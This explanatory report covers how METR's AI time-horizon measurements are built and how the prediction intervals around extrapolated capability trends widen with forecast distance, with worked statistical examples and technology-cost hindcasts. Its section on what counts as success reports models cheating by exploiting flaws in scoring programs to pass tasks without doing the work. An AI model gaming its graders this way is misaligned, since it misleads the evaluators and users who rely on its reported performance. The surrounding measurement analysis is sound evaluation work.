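# How prediction intervals widen when AI capability trends are extrapolated further ahead

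## What is being extrapolated, and what does an interval around the forecast claim?

Trend extrapolation is a common way to forecast AI progress. A forecaster fits a curve to past measurements of AI systems and extends it to estimate when it will reach some level of interest, such as the ability to do a month of skilled work unaided. The measurements are noisy and nobody knows whether the trend will continue, so a careful forecast gives a range with a probability attached, and the range widens the further ahead the forecast reaches.

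The most commonly extrapolated series comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. The series tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes to do it, that a model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%.

### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR starts with a suite of self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with a suite of tasks that take people from seconds to hours. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes a person three seconds, writing a script to convert data files takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a trading simulator with custom graphics-chip code takes 8 hours.

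Professionals with about five years' experience on average are then timed doing the tasks. The geometric mean of the successful attempts' times is used as the task's length. The chart looks more precise than these timings justify. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) count 228 tasks in the enlarged suite that METR used until May 2026, typically with about four human attempts each. For 29% of the tasks, there is no usable timing and an expert's estimate is used instead.

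The AI model attempts each task several times, and every run counts as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, an S-shaped function that turns task length into a probability of success:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, and h and β are fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is one hour and β is 0.86. The curve then gives 80% success on 12-minute tasks, 50% on one-hour tasks and 20% on five-hour tasks. In this example the 80% horizon is five times shorter than the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter.

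A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model with that horizon doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the job, such as a freelancer, rather than a specialist who already knows the project.

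### Why a straight line means exponential growth

METR plots each model's horizon against its release date, with a logarithmic vertical axis. Equal heights on such an axis stand for equal ratios, so the step from one minute to two is as tall as the step from one hour to two. If the horizon H starts at H₀ and doubles every T months, then after d months

H = H₀ × 2^(d/T), and so log₂ H = log₂ H₀ + d/T.

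The right-hand equation is a straight line in d. Its slope, 1/T, is the number of doublings per month, where T is the doubling time in months.

A doubling time can be calculated from just two models. Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 3 hours for GPT-5, from August 2025. That is a 45-fold rise, or about 5.5 doublings, in 29 months, which works out to one doubling every 5.3 months. If the end point is instead Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at 12 hours, the doubling time is 4.7 months. Changing one model therefore shifts the estimate by more than half a month, and METR's own interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. For this reason METR uses all the frontier models, and fits the line that minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances between the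 line and the points on the logarithmic scale.

The procedure does not force the points onto a line. Nguyen and Fithian stress that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so the exponential growth is an empirical finding, which they do not dispute. They object to the units. When they allowed the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI to be nonlinear, the curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. Under that fit, going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look identical on the chart. A forecaster who extends the line is assuming that a doubling at the top of the scale will be about as hard as the average doubling lower down.

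### The trend as it stands

In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days, about seven months, for models released since 2019, which is growth of 3.4 times a year. That estimate is now out of date, and the paper already contained signs of faster growth. A fit to 2024 models alone gave 143 days, and OpenAI's o3 lay well above the long-run trend line.

METR's current statement is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, posted by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues on 20 November 2026. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months on the earlier plot and says that some capabilities are still improving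 exponentially. Other press reports put the doubling time over the old and new suites at about 3.6 months, which would mean tenfold growth a year, compared with eightfold for four months. This central estimate is second-hand and should not carry much weight without its interval. If the interval were proportionally as wide as the one in the 2025 paper, it would run from about 2.9 to 4.2 months, and we could not distinguish a doubling time of 3.6 months from one of four.

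The estimated slope of the trend has been more robust than the individual horizon estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the older data to allow for failed human attempts and uncertainty in the human timings, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The check did not cover the possibility that METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and distort the estimated doubling time.

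All of this concerns tasks that a program can check. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff did not find any of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that the tasks models complete with 80% success in real work are about 9 minutes long inside Google and, after his own adjustments, 16 minutes long inside OpenAI. Estimates on METR's scale are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

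The gap's effect on a forecast depends on whether the gap is constant. Naam points out that even a 100-fold gap is only about seven doublings, which at four months each means a delay of a little over two years. But he also reports that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations imply, and if that continues, no fixed delay will correct the forecast. A few months of data from one company don't yet establish a rival trend, but they are a reason for forecasters to state exactly which quantity they are predicting.

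### Three kinds of interval

Forecasters usually call the gap between the last data point and the date they are forecasting the "forecast horizon". This report uses "forecast distance" instead, to avoid confusion with the quantity called time horizon.

An invented example shows how the kinds of interval differ. Nine models are released at three-month intervals over two years. The best-fitting line doubles every four months and is at 4 hours on the date of the last release. The models scatter around it with a standard deviation of half a doubling, a factor of about 1.4. Eight months after the last release, the line reaches 16 hours.

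A confidence interval answers the question of where the true line lies at that date. Its standard error is

s × √(1/n + (x − x̄)²/S)

where s is the scatter (0.5 doublings), n the number of models (9), x − x̄ the gap between the target date and the average release date (20 months), and S the sum of the squared gaps between each release date and that average (540). The result is 0.46 doublings. With nine points, an 80% interval extends 1.415 standard errors each way, which comes to 0.65 doublings, or a factor of 1.57. The 80% confidence interval runs from about 10 to 25 hours.

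A prediction interval answers the question that most readers of a forecast have in mind, namely where an actual model released at that date will land. A new model will scatter around the line as the old ones did, so the expression under the root gains a 1:

s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/S)

The standard error rises to 0.68 doublings, and the 80% prediction interval runs from about 8 to 31 hours. More data would shrink the confidence interval towards zero width, but it would not remove the 1 added in the prediction variance formula, which accounts for the scatter of individual results around the trend.

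A credible interval comes from Bayesian statistics, where the analyst starts with beliefs about the unknown quantities (the prior) and updates them on the data. An 80% credible interval has an 80% probability of containing the true line, given the statistical model, the prior and the data. For a confidence interval, the 80% is how often the procedure would produce a range containing the true line over many repetitions. The two intervals coincide if the prior favours no slope or level over another and a matching prior is used for the scatter. The Bayesian range for a new AI model then also matches the prediction interval.

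An informative prior can change both the central forecast and its credible interval. Suppose the analyst's prior centres on the old seven-month doubling time, is as precise about the slope as the nine data points are, and carries no information about the level. The updated slope is then halfway between the prior's slope and the slope fitted to the data, which gives a doubling time of 5.1 months. The trend line reaches 7.6 hours at the target date, half the forecast from the same data without this prior. Its 80% credible interval at that date is about 5.6 to 10.4 hours, taking the scatter as known. A credible interval for an AI trend should therefore be reported with its prior.

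A confidence interval for a trend is easy to mistake for a prediction interval. Kwa and colleagues gave a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days for their doubling time, which corresponds to growth by a factor of 2.9 to 4.6 a year. They used a bootstrap, randomly resampling task families, tasks and runs from their own data 10,000 times to see how much the estimate changed. The interval reflects uncertainty from which tasks were sampled. The set of models stayed fixed, so the interval doesn't account for how far the next model will fall from the trend line, and it would be a mistake to extend it to a future date and use it as a prediction interval.

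### Coverage

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. Over many forecasts, 80% prediction intervals should contain about 80% of the outcomes. In the example above, if a forecaster gave the confidence interval of 10 to 25 hours as the range for the next model, the result would fall inside it only about 63% of the time, even though the straight line was exactly right.

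Checking coverage takes many forecasts. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who issues ten independent 80% intervals still has a 12% chance of six hits or fewer. Forecasts of AI trends are also rarely independent. Ten forecasts read off one fitted line share its slope, and if that slope is too shallow, the outcomes will tend to land above their intervals together, so the ten provide little more evidence than one or two independent forecasts would. Coverage alone is also not enough to judge a forecaster, since a range from one minute to one century would hardly ever miss. Among forecasters whose intervals have the right coverage, the one with the narrowest intervals is the most useful.

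The 80% on a calculated interval is conditional on the assumptions behind the arithmetic. The interval in the example allowed for error in the starting level, which is where the line stands at the last data point, and for slope error, a mistake in the fitted growth rate. The calculation treated each model's deviation from the line as a one-off that the next model does not inherit. But a new training method may lift every later model, and such shocks add up, so they need an allowance of their own. The example also assumed that the trend was a straight line. Growth might instead be superexponential, with each doubling quicker than the one before, or it might follow a logistic curve and level off, and no formula that starts from a straight line accounts for either possibility.

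## How uncertain is the starting point?

In the invented forecast above, the fitted line stood at 4 hours on the date of the last release. The formulas that gave the intervals for eight months ahead also apply on that date, when the forecast distance is zero. They give an 80% confidence interval of 3.0 to 5.4 hours for the line, and an 80% prediction interval of 2.3 to 7.1 hours for a model released that day. The top of the prediction interval is therefore about three times the bottom even with no extrapolation.

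Even that interval is too narrow for the real data. The formulas estimate the noise from how far the models scatter around the line, so they miss any error that raises every model's horizon by the same factor. METR's time horizons may contain large errors of this kind, and the newest estimates are the least certain.

### Intervals for single models

METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A researcher who co-wrote the original time-horizon paper said he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate was about 12 hours, with a wider interval of 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR reported "at least 16 hours" for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

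The top of the Opus 4.6 interval is 13 times the bottom, or 3.7 doublings. At four months per doubling, that is 15 months of growth, so a crossing date calculated from this model alone would be uncertain by 15 months. If the errors are roughly normal on the logarithmic scale, an 80% interval would still span a factor of about five. Earlier models had 95% intervals that extended about a factor of two in each direction.

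METR computes these intervals separately for each model, using the bootstrap described earlier. The suite's roughly 230 tasks fall into about 80 families of similar tasks. In each repetition, the program draws families at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others drop out. It then does the same for the tasks within each family and the attempts within each task. The interval is the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. Each task's weight is one over the square root of its family's size, so that large families don't dominate.

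The bootstrap accounts for random variation in the attempts and in the choice of tasks, but it treats the human time for each task, the shape of the curve and the rules for scoring a run as fixed. In a note dated 20 March 2026, METR estimated how much several of these choices matter for recent models.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the 50% horizon | Effect on the 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
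| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 either way; already in the published intervals | Also in the published intervals |
| Shape of the success curve | Down by up to 35% | Up by up to 100% |
| Leaving out the public tasks | Usually small; down 40% for Opus 4.6 | Down for most recent models |
| Noise in the human times | Down by perhaps 30%, with 0 to 60% possible | Up by perhaps 20%, with 0 to 50% possible |
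| More complex statistical models | Unclear; unlikely to fall outside the intervals | Unclear |

Most of the alternatives lower the 50% horizon, so the published figures for the newest models are probably too high, though the adjusted values mostly stay inside the published intervals.

### Few long tasks

The roughly 230 tasks have to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, and none is longer than 30 hours. Estimating a model's horizon precisely requires tasks that it fails as well as tasks that it passes. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little to set an upper limit. As a result, the upper end of its interval is 5.5 times the estimate, while the estimate is only 2.4 times the lower end.

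A handful of tasks can decide a model's estimated time horizon. About 15% of METR's task suite is public, and when METR removed those tasks, the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of them, which Opus 4.5 had never completed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. METR suspects instead that the model is good at optimisation problems, which RE-Bench favours.

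METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged task suite as nearly saturated. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. Mythos Preview's interval is proportionally narrower than Opus 4.6's, but that doesn't make it the better measurement, because the bootstrap only resamples tasks in the suite, and none of them is longer than 30 hours.

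### Noise in the human times

Most of the longer tasks have only an estimate of how long a human would take, with no timed attempt. METR measured the error using tasks with several successful human attempts and tasks with both an estimate and a timing. About 80% of single attempts fell within a factor of three of the "true" length, and about 80% of estimates fell within a factor of four. Averaging attempts reduces the error, and under METR's noise model the geometric mean of four successful attempts would fall within a factor of about 1.65 of the true length 80% of the time. An expert's estimate is about as informative as half of one timed attempt.

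With random errors of this size, some tasks are listed among the longest because someone overestimated them, so the longest listed lengths are too long on average. A model that passes these tasks gets credit for longer work than it did.

METR tried to correct for noise in the task lengths with a method called SIMEX. It added more noise, measured how the horizon changed as the noise grew, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered the horizon for Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. The correction is itself an extrapolation, and METR warned against relying on it. Adding as much noise as the data probably already contains sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

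ErnestScribbler found that including failed human attempts has the opposite effect, raising horizons by 28 to 47%. METR leaves these attempts out because it considers many of the failures unrelated to the task's difficulty. But a person giving up after six hours is still some evidence that the task takes longer than six hours. If both corrections applied in full, they would nearly cancel out for Opus 4.6.

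### The logistic curve and the regularisation mistake

The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but real models occasionally fail them. A failure with a predicted probability of one in a thousand strongly affects the fit. It makes the whole curve shallower, so the curve falls to 50% success at a longer task length.

METR tested how much a few failures on easy tasks affect its time horizon estimates by counting every failure on a task under 15 minutes as a success. The 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 dropped from 12 hours to 9, even though the model's record had improved, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

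The correction of 3 March 2026 concerned the same slope. METR chooses the horizon h and slope β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. Its software had also been applying a penalty proportional to β², a standard technique called regularisation, which favours shallow curves. This raised the estimated 50% horizons of strong models, whose curves cross 50% near the suite's longest tasks, and tended to lower those of weak models. Removing the penalty's effect cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

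METR then tried eleven other ways of relating success to task length, and the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 between reasonable methods. To compare the methods, METR repeatedly left out one task family, refitted the curve and predicted the results on the missing family. A logistic curve with a single slope for all models predicted best. It puts the Opus 4.6 horizon at a little over 8 hours, about a third below the published figure. The lower figure is worth taking seriously, though one test on a saturated suite isn't conclusive.

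### What counts as success

Every method so far assumes the recorded passes and failures are correct. But a model can cheat, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program to pass without doing the work. METR usually flags suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, then several people review them and settle the scores.

The scoring of cheating affected METR's June 2026 time-horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than anything else did. Depending on the scoring, the estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours. It is lower when cheating runs count as failures and higher when they count as successes. The lowest figure is slightly below the estimate for Opus 4.6, and the highest is more than 20 times that estimate. METR did not consider the figures robust, and the two larger ones are far above the 16-hour ceiling.

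Each way of scoring cheating is reasonable. Counting it as failure makes sense for someone who wants to know what useful work a model will do, but it understates the model's ability if the model could have done the task honestly. More data would not resolve this, because the disagreement is about which quantity to measure. A forecast that starts from such a model should state the scoring rule and, if the choice is open, give a separate starting level for each rule.

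### What the November 2026 suite changes

The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added address the shortage at the top of the scale by again giving the strongest models work that they may fail. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks of about one working week, or around 40 hours. This second-hand figure is well above the old ceiling. If its interval were proportionally as wide as the one for Opus 4.6, it would run from about 17 to 220 hours. The new tasks should narrow that range, but timing people on longer tasks costs more, and estimated lengths are noisier than measured ones.

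The update's judgement tasks, on which the models did badly, are a harder problem because no program can check the answers. Kinniment and colleagues' post has "getting harder to measure" in its title, and tasks like these are a large part of the difficulty. As Newsroom America explains, developers train models heavily on coding and mathematics, where a program can check the result, but find it harder to train them where success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a new research direction. A horizon measured on checkable tasks may therefore be a poor guide to how models perform on other tasks.

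OpenAI's *Research acceleration* illustrates how much the level depends on the choice of work. In October, agents succeeded on 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. A logistic curve through these two figures crosses 50% at a little over two hours. Success rates also ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. Estimates of a working week on METR's suite and about two hours on OpenAI's tasks can both be correct because the tasks differ.

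### Why the growth rate is better known than any one level

Many of these errors affect all models together. If the suite's ten-hour tasks happen to be easy for AI, every model that reaches them looks better than it should. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR based its results on a very small and biased sample of people. If those people were slower than typical professionals, every task would look too long and every horizon would be too high. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error like that moves the whole line up or down on the logarithmic chart without changing its slope.

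The invented example of nine models shows the size of the effect. Suppose each measured horizon has an error with a standard deviation of half a doubling, which matches METR's usual factor of two either way. Suppose also that most of this is an error of 0.4 doublings common to all nine models, and that the rest, 0.3 doublings, is specific to each model (the squares add up: 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25). Only the model-specific part disturbs the slope, whose standard error is

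0.3 / √540 = 0.013 doublings per month,

or about 5% of the slope. The level of the line on the last release date has a standard error of 0.44 doublings, because the common error never averages out. At 95% confidence, the doubling time is then known to within about 10%, and the level only to within a factor of 1.8.

METR makes the same argument about the real series. It hardly matters whether GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, had a horizon of half a second or three seconds, because the trend covers several orders of magnitude. This holds only if all the models share the same errors, and near the top of a saturated suite they do not. METR's noise correction changed 50% horizons little for models before Opus 4.5 but changed Opus 4.6's substantially. The regularisation mistake was also uneven. It raised the estimated horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones, which steepened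 the trend. Errors in the newest models matter most because those points lie at the end of the line. If the horizons of the last two models in the example were too high by 0.65 doublings, the amount SIMEX removed from Opus 4.6, correcting them would lengthen the doubling time from 4 months to about 4.5.

Most of the longer tasks lack human timings, so their lengths are estimated. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that a systematic error in these estimates could lead METR to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

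Replacing the suite partway along the trend causes a similar problem. Suppose METR measured the last four of the nine models on a new suite, with its own common error of 0.4 doublings, independent of the old one. The two suites would then typically disagree by 0.57 doublings, a factor of about 1.5. If the new suite gave longer horizons by that factor, the fitted doubling time would fall from 4 months to 3.6, and if it gave shorter ones, the doubling time would rise to 4.6. The press reported doubling times of 4 months for METR's earlier plot and 3.6 months for the November update. A modest mismatch between suites would be enough to produce that whole change, though this doesn't mean the new tasks are too easy.

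The remedy is to run the same models on both suites and compare. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, it re-estimated 14 of 33 models, and the new values generally lay within the old intervals (METR, 2026). This is weak reassurance, because intervals of a factor of two either way would easily hide a mismatch of 1.5. METR also could not run the oldest models, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, on the new suite without major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update, describes the main news as faster growth, about tenfold a year compared with the old doubling every seven months. Not all of the speed-up came from the new tasks, since the original suite had already shown faster growth among the 2024 models.

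## How fast should the interval widen with forecast distance?

An error in a trend line's slope causes a forecast error that grows with every month of forecast distance. This error is small at first, but after a few years it can exceed the uncertainty in the starting level.

### Slope error alone

Kwa and colleagues' 95% interval for the doubling time ran from 166 to 240 days. Suppose the starting level is exactly right and only the slope is uncertain. After D days, the fast end of the interval gives growth by a factor of 2^(D/166), and the slow end gives 2^(D/240). Dividing one by the other gives the ratio of the upper forecast to the lower:

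2^(D/166 − D/240) = 2^(0.00186 × D)

After one year, the exponent is 0.68 and the ratio is 1.6. After three years, they are 2.03 and 4.1. After five years, they are 3.39 and 10.5.

The trend is now steeper, with a reported doubling time of 3.6 months and an assumed interval of 2.9 to 4.2 months. With these values, the same calculation gives much wider forecast intervals.

| Forecast distance | Upper ÷ lower forecast, doubling time 166 to 240 days | Upper ÷ lower forecast, doubling time 2.9 to 4.2 months |
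|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 3 years | 4.1 | 14 |
| 5 years | 10.5 | 85 |

The two intervals have the same relative width, so under either trend the upper and lower forecasts move apart by about 0.38 doublings for every doubling of the central forecast. The faster trend has almost twice as many doublings per year, so uncertainty per year has almost doubled since 2025. A three-year forecast would be as narrow as it was in 2025 only if the doubling time were known almost twice as precisely.

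A small slope error matters when the doubling time is 4 months. Shortening it by 10%, slightly more than any of ErnestScribbler's reanalyses did, gives 3.6 months and adds one doubling to a three-year forecast.

### Prediction from a regression line

The calculation above leaves out the uncertainty in the starting level and the scatter of individual models. The prediction formula used for the invented series of nine models includes both. It also suits METR's trend, which *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* describes as an ordinary least-squares fit. Written as a variance, the formula is

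s² × (1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx)

The symbols are the same as before, with x₀ for the date of the forecast and Sxx for the sum of the squared gaps between the release dates and their average.

- The 1, for the new model's own scatter, is the same at every distance.
- 1/n represents the error in the height of the line at the average release date, and it shrinks as models accumulate.
- The fraction (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx represents slope error. A fitted line pivots around the middle of the data and not around the last point, so the slope has already added some error by the date of the last release.

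In the invented series, where Sxx is 540, the slope term is 0.27 at the last release, 0.74 eight months later and 2.4 after two years. The term passes 1 about 11 months after the last release and is the largest part of the variance from then on.

The denominator Sxx depends mostly on how much time the data cover. If eight more models had followed the original nine at the same three-month spacing, the record would cover four years, Sxx would be 3,672 and the standard error of the slope would fall by a factor of 2.6. Adding the eight models within the original two years would raise Sxx only to 918 and reduce the standard error by a factor of 1.3. Extending the record therefore improves the slope estimate more than adding models within the same period, provided that the slope was the same throughout.

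The formula also assumes that deviations from the line are temporary and independent of each other. This assumption fails if later models keep the benefit of a better training method.

### When shocks persist

A random walk with drift is the simplest model in which shocks last. Each value equals the previous value, plus an average step μ (the drift), plus a random shock:

y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + n_t

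For an AI forecast, y would be the logarithm of the time horizon. Shocks do not fade, so the current value contains the sum of all past shocks, and the forecast starts from the latest point instead of a fitted line.

The choice between a regression and a random walk affects the central forecast as well as the interval. Suppose the first eight of the nine models lie exactly on a line that doubles every four months, and the last reaches 8 hours when the line predicts 4. The regression treats most of that gap as noise and forecasts 11 hours for a model released four months later. The random walk treats all of it as lasting progress and raises its estimate of the average step, so it forecasts 18 hours.

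The intervals differ much more. If the shocks in a random walk had a standard deviation of 0.58 doublings per release, nine points from it would typically scatter around their own fitted line by half a doubling. A forecaster who sees only that scatter could therefore use either model. The table gives the 80% prediction interval under each model, as a factor above and below the central forecast.

| Months after the last release | Temporary deviations (regression) | Lasting shocks (random walk) |
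|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| 24 | 2.5 | 9.9 |
| 36 | 3.1 | 23 |

For the next release, the random walk and the regression give the same interval. Three years out, the random walk's interval extends a factor of 23 above and below the forecast, while the regression's extends a factor of 3. Seeing one or two new AI models perform as forecast would therefore tell us very little about which method is right.

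Statistical tests can distinguish the two models in a long series but not in a short one. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, had this problem with technology cost records, many of them only 15 or 20 years long. They chose the random walk because it forecast better on average, especially at short distances.

AI time horizons probably deviate from the trend in both temporary and lasting ways. Measurement error is mostly temporary, since one model's luck on the tasks doesn't carry over to the next. The previous section's estimates suggest that it accounts for a good deal of the scatter. Advances in training persist, and errors that the task suite introduces for every model last at least until METR replaces the suite. The interval will therefore be too wide if all the scatter is treated as lasting shocks and too narrow if it is all treated as noise.

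### Deriving the Farmer and Lafond formula

Farmer and Lafond worked out how fast the errors of a random-walk forecast should grow. Let K be the standard deviation of the shocks and τ the number of steps ahead. The actual value after τ steps is

y_{t+τ} = y_t + μτ + (the sum of τ new shocks)

The forecaster does not know μ and uses the average of the last m steps, written μ̂. The forecast is then y_t + μ̂τ. Subtracting it from the actual value gives the error:

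error = τ(μ − μ̂) + (the sum of τ new shocks)

The part τ(μ − μ̂) is slope error. An average of m independent steps has variance K²/m, and multiplying it by τ multiplies the variance by τ², which gives K²τ²/m. The new shocks are independent, so their variances add up to K²τ. Past shocks determine the slope error and future shocks determine the rest, so the two parts are also independent, and the total variance is

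K²(τ + τ²/m)

The forecaster has to estimate K from the same m steps. With so little data the estimate K̂ is itself unreliable, and the error divided by K̂ follows a Student t distribution, which resembles the normal bell curve but has fatter tails. Its variance here is (m − 1)/(m − 3). The expected squared error, measured in units of K̂, is therefore

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The correction for an unknown K is small when the record is long. It multiplies the squared error by 1.07 when m is 33 and by 1.29 when m is 10. It doubles the squared error when m is 5, and the expected squared error is infinite when m is 3.

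The next table shows how the interval widens for a record of ten past steps, without the Student t correction. The standard error of the forecast is the figure in the last column multiplied by K̂.

| Steps ahead (τ) | Accumulated shocks, √τ | Slope error, τ/√m | Both together, √(τ + τ²/m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.63 | 1.55 |
| 5 | 2.24 | 1.58 | 2.74 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 4.47 |
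| 20 | 4.47 | 6.32 | 7.75 |

Suppose the shocks have a standard deviation of half a doubling per step. Ten steps ahead, the standard error is 2.24 doublings. The 80% multiplier for a Student t distribution with nine degrees of freedom is 1.383, so the 80% interval extends 3.1 doublings, or a factor of 8.5, on either side of the forecast.

Accumulated shocks contribute more than slope error while τ is below m, because τ is then larger than τ²/m. The two are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the record reaches back, and beyond that point slope error is larger. Doubling the distance from 1 step to 2 widens the interval by a factor of 1.48, and doubling it from 10 to 20 widens it by 1.73. At very long distances the factor approaches 2, which is what slope error alone would give.

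### Hindcasts for 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with hindcasts, which are forecasts made as if from a past date using only the data available then. They began with cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, industrial chemicals, beer and DNA sequencing. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount.

For every possible starting year, Farmer and Lafond used the five most recent yearly changes to calculate the average change and the size of the shocks, then forecast each later year in the record. This gave 8,212 forecasts, 6,391 of them no more than 20 years ahead. They divided each error by the estimated shock size for that technology so that they could pool volatile technologies with steady ones. Many of the forecasts overlap in time, so the errors are far from independent. To allow for this, they also simulated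 many artificial datasets of the same shape and checked how much the results varied by chance.

The errors grew with forecast distance at nearly the rate that τ + τ²/m predicts. But with independent shocks, the formula predicted squared errors about half as large as the real ones, a gap well outside the range of the simulations.

Farmer and Lafond fixed this by letting the shocks be autocorrelated, so that a fraction θ of each year's shock is repeated the following year. A shock therefore eventually moves the series by 1 + θ times its original size, and good or bad years come in runs. These runs also distort the slope estimate, since a few good years in a five-year window look like a faster trend.

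A θ of 0.63 matched the errors at nearly every distance up to 20 years. For a record of ten steps, this autocorrelation barely changes the width of the interval one step ahead, but raises it from 2.74 to 3.56 at five steps and from 7.75 to 10.4 at twenty, an increase of 30 to 35%.

The value 0.63 deserves some caution. Farmer and Lafond chose it because it reproduced the forecast errors, but estimating θ directly from the cost records gave an average of only about 0.25, which their tests rejected. They thought the short records might explain the discrepancy, but they could not establish that the model was correctly specified, and θ may be compensating for errors that have some other cause. Still, fitting the errors at twenty forecast distances with a single value of θ is a much stricter test than fitting them at one distance.

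The choice of technologies probably makes the results look better than they should. Farmer and Lafond excluded 13 technologies, including nuclear electricity and crude oil, based on their full records, which covered the years the hindcasts would have had to predict. A forecaster at the time could not have known which trends would fail to show lasting improvement. The hindcasts are therefore a good guide to how errors grow when a trend continues in some form, but a weaker guide to how likely it is to continue.

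Two other results are relevant to AI. Forecast errors fell as the window grew from 4 to 16 past steps, by about as much as the formula predicts for a constant slope, so old data remained useful. Progress also had a slight tendency to fall short of the forecasts at long distances, though this was not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead.

Their forecast for solar panels used 33 years of data, in which prices fell by about 10% a year with yearly shocks of about 15%. The formula gave roughly a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. The same inputs give a central forecast of about 15 cents per watt in 2030, down from 82 cents in 2013, with a 95% interval from about 2 cents to $1.18. The top of that interval is about 60 times the bottom, even though the 17-year forecast is only about half as long as the price record.

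Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) applied the same reasoning to 51 products and technologies in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, using cumulative production instead of time. Their error formula also has one part for accumulated shocks and one for slope error. If production grows at a constant rate, their formula reduces to the one above. If past growth was steady and production grows twice as fast during the forecast, the slope part of the squared error quadruples.

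For AI, the counterpart of production might be the computing power used in training. Past variation in its growth would help to estimate the slope, because it would show how capability responds to faster and slower growth. But Lafond and colleagues assume that future production is known, whereas an AI forecaster would also have to predict future computing power, which adds error.

### What carries over to AI

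The general shape of the formula should carry over to AI capability trends, because any forecaster has to estimate a slope from a limited record and faces future shocks. The formula's numerical values are harder to apply to these trends.

AI time horizons are growing faster than any technology improved in Farmer and Lafond's data. A time horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold a year, while the cost of DNA sequencing, their fastest technology, fell by a factor of about 2.3 a year. They also found that technologies that improved faster had larger shocks. Their fitted line puts the standard deviation of the yearly shock at 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, both in natural logarithms. For eightfold growth, this gives a standard deviation of about 2.3 doublings a year around an average of three. This is not a usable estimate for AI, because eightfold growth is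 far outside the range of their data and a time horizon is not a cost, but it is a reason to doubt that a fast trend will also be smooth.

#### Few and unevenly spaced models

The formula uses equal time steps, which are one year long in the cost data. But AI models come out at irregular intervals, and METR may take some time to measure a model after its release or skip it. A forecaster can handle the gaps by making the variance of the shocks proportional to elapsed time, so that a six-month gap contributes twice the variance of a three-month gap.

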